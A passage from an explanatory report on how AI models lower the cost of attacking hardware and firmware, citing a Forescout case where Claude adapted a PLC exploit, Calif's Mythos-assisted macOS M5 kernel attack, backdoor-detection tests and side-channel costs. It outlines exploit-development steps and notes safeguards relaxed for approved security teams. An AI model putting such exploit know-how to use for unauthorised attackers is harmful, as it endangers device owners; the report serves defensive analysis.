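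Anthropic warned that owners of servers with the EDK II flaw may wait months for an update, but some of the products Forescout examined will never receive one. Forescout searched the firmware of a discontinued wireless access point whose maker had gone out of business, and found seven flaws specific to that device, including administrator credentials that nobody can change and a memory overflow in the process for uploading new firmware.

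A buyer can also use AI to look for backdoors in closed firmware, with less success so far. HackerNoon describes a test on small and medium-sized compiled programs, developed with the reverse engineer Michał Kowalczyk. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, found relatively obvious backdoors only 49% of the time, and most models often flagged clean programs. A convincing report of a backdoor would still be worth checking, but a clean result would be little reason to trust a device. An attacker using the same model has an easier job because they need to find only one usable flaw.

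### From a flaw to a working attack

Finding a flaw in firmware doesn't by itself give an attacker control of the device. In September 2026, Forescout reported an attempt to gain control of a programmable logic controller, a small industrial computer that operates machinery. The researchers already had a working attack on one WAGO controller and asked Claude to adapt it to a related model. Claude had that model's firmware and a real device to test on, but no source code and no debugger to observe the program as it ran.

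The flaw was in a file-transfer server that copied a username into memory without checking its length. Claude produced an input that crashed the controller, then spent several sessions on false leads while trying to run code on it. The researchers switched to a version of Claude that could handle more text at once, showed it where the firmware copied the username, and helped it decompile functions.

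Claude then noticed that the controller always crashed at the same point, whatever code it sent, because a function overwrote 256 bytes with zeros and erased the code before it could run. Claude kept the code in memory by leaving out the characters that normally end a command. It then took 12 minutes to go from a harmless test program to two programs that sent network messages from the controller.

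The final stage cost $535.74 and took eight and a half hours of session time over several days. Forescout concedes that the same researcher might have done the job faster and more cheaply without AI. When the team tried to turn the attack into a remotely controlled implant, one of Claude's programs wrote to the wrong area of memory and ruined the controller.

An attacker could practise on limiters they had bought, and ruining a few would matter little to a state. Crashing the limiter actually in use would matter more. If it blocks all traffic when it fails, each crash interrupts the service and gives the owner a reason to investigate.

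An outsider could also obtain almost everything the experiment needed, apart from expertise and a model that would help with the work. Anthropic's models block some requests for exploit development by default, but Forescout has been accepted into an Anthropic programme that relaxes these safeguards for approved security teams. An anonymous attacker may therefore get less help from the same models.

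### Apple's M5 and its memory protection

AI found memory errors most easily in the network stacks, and Apple's newer chips have a hardware check against these errors. Each block of memory has a small tag, and a pointer, the value a program uses to find a block, must have the same tag. The processor compares the two tags and stops the access if they differ. The system, called Memory Integrity Enforcement, builds on a 2019 specification from Arm, according to 9to5Mac's *Calif team details how Anthropic Mythos helped build a working macOS exploit*.

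In May 2026 the security company Calif announced the first public attack to corrupt the macOS kernel's memory on an M5 chip with this protection switched on. The attack lets someone with an ordinary user account take full control of the Mac. The team had help from Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic first released only to selected companies and open-source developers.

Calif reports no defect in the tag check. The attack used two errors in the kernel code that connects to file servers. *Apple MIE Exploitation Challenge* (Blazakis, Dang and Maine, 2026) describes both errors in detail.

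In the first, the Mac sends a server a request to look up a file by its number, and a malicious server returns a different type of response. The kernel reads the response according to its label without checking that the type matches the request, so it treats the file number, which the attacker can choose, as a pointer. In the second, the kernel reserves a large block of memory for incoming data without clearing it. The server reports success but sends nothing, and the kernel passes the block to the attacker's program with its old contents.

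The tag check would not stop the second error, because the kernel is reading its own block through a valid pointer. The false pointer in the first error should be harder to use, since it needs a matching tag. The leaked memory might have supplied valid pointers with their tags, but this is a guess. Blazakis and colleagues left the explanation of how the two errors led to full control for a conference talk in August and a later report. Their description so far fits an attack that bypassed the check rather than broke it. Apple fixed both errors in macOS 26.6.

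People did much of the work. Bruce Dang found the errors on 25 April, Dion Blazakis joined Calif on 27 April, Josh Maine built the tools, and the attack worked by 1 May. Calif credits Mythos Preview with helping to identify the errors and assisting throughout. The model found the errors quickly because they were of familiar types, but getting past a new protection required human expertise. There is no comparison with a similar team working without the model, so the time it saved is unknown.

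Apple publishes the source of both components, so the case also doesn't test closed code. It is better evidence about what a hardware check can guarantee. Apple's check enforces a rule about tags, but an attacker can obey that rule and still take control of the Mac, which is what the owner wants to prevent. A limiter's rule is closer to what its owner wants, because it holds no matter who controls the server.

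A security update can reveal the flaw it fixes, even when the vendor withholds the source code. ironPeak compared the compiled macOS kernel before and after an update that fixed another flaw reported by Calif. The fix consisted of two instructions, which were enough to explain the flaw. Attackers can make the same comparison, probably faster with AI.

### Getting secrets out of a finished chip

A limiter's fixed circuit, boot ROM and secret keys may not be in any file an attacker can obtain. In that case, the attacker has to study the chip itself by photographing its circuits, measuring it as it runs or disturbing it to cause errors. There is much less public evidence on what current AI agents add to these methods than on what they add to software analysis.

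To recover an unknown circuit, a laboratory removes the chip's layers one at a time and photographs each. Software identifies the cells and traces the wires between them, and an analyst then works out what the resulting network of gates does. Researchers have used neural networks to read these images for years. Language models might help with the last step, since a list of gates is text, though it lacks the names and comments that make source code easier to understand.

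Microscope imaging remains a bottleneck. Puschner and colleagues compared four chips with their design files, which took 146 hours of imaging and 14 hours of running the software. Software that finished instantly would have saved only 9% of the total time. Recovering an unknown circuit takes more microscope time because the wiring layers must be imaged too, but it also takes far more analysis, so AI could save a larger share of the time there.

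Side-channel attacks measure something that depends on a secret, such as a chip's power consumption while it uses a key. The attacker guesses part of the key, predicts how the power should vary if the guess is right, and compares the prediction with the measurements. If the correct guess has a correlation of *ρ* with the measurements, the number of measurements needed grows roughly in proportion to

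1/*ρ*²

A signal ten times weaker therefore needs a hundred times as many measurements. At 100 measurements a second, 10,000 take less than two minutes, but a million take almost three hours.

Neural networks can align measurements that are slightly offset in time and combine several faint signals into a stronger one, so an attack needs fewer measurements. They can't recover information that the probe never picked up. Skorobogatov and Woods needed only about a day to extract the ProASIC3's key in 2012, without today's models. For an attack like that, AI would mainly help someone who lacked their experience.

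The voltage glitches that OpenTitan's firmware guards against are a form of fault injection. The attacker has to find the right moment, voltage and duration for the glitch. Suppose there are 1,000 possible moments, 20 voltages and 20 durations, or 400,000 combinations. Trying them all at one per second would take about 4.6 days. A program that learned from earlier attempts and needed only a tenth as many would finish in about 11 hours. Someone would still have to connect the equipment and replace any chips that the attempts destroyed.

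Equipment and measurement therefore probably limit these attacks more than the ability to read code does. But equipment can become cheaper without AI, as happened with the memory interposers used against Intel and AMD processors.

A laboratory may also need to do the difficult work of extracting a boot ROM only once, because every chip with that version of the ROM contains the same code. The extracted code is an ordinary compiled program, which the laboratory can give to an AI model or publish for others to search. A vendor can therefore rely on its boot ROM staying secret only until someone first extracts it.

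### Where AI lowers an attacker's costs first

Nobody has tested one model against every layer of the same device, so the order in this table is an inference from separate cases.

| Target | What the attacker can study | What probably remains expensive |
|---|---|---|
| Open firmware and RTL | Source code | Checking the reported flaws |
| Compiled firmware | A file from an update or a device | Reconstructing the program; more false alarms |
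| A working attack on a closed device | Its firmware and a device to test on | Expert guidance; crashes and ruined devices |
| A circuit in an FPGA | A bitstream, often encrypted or in a secret format | Decrypting or interpreting the file |
| A finished chip | The chip itself | Equipment, samples and measurement |

The evidence is strongest for the first two rows. Mjolnir's scans of open designs cost about $15 per confirmed finding, and analyzing the network stacks cost a similar amount, though the two projects confirmed flaws by different standards. The evidence for the third row comes mainly from one controller. The placement of FPGA circuits is the least certain, because an attacker may not need to understand the whole file. Red Balloon defeated Cisco's trust anchor by changing 15 bytes.

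Among the three limiter designs, this order favours the slow link and the counting circuit over a microcontroller with a network stack. AI can already search firmware like the microcontroller's for vulnerabilities cheaply, with or without the source. A counting circuit gives a remote attacker less to analyse, provided nobody outside the building can reach its configuration ports.
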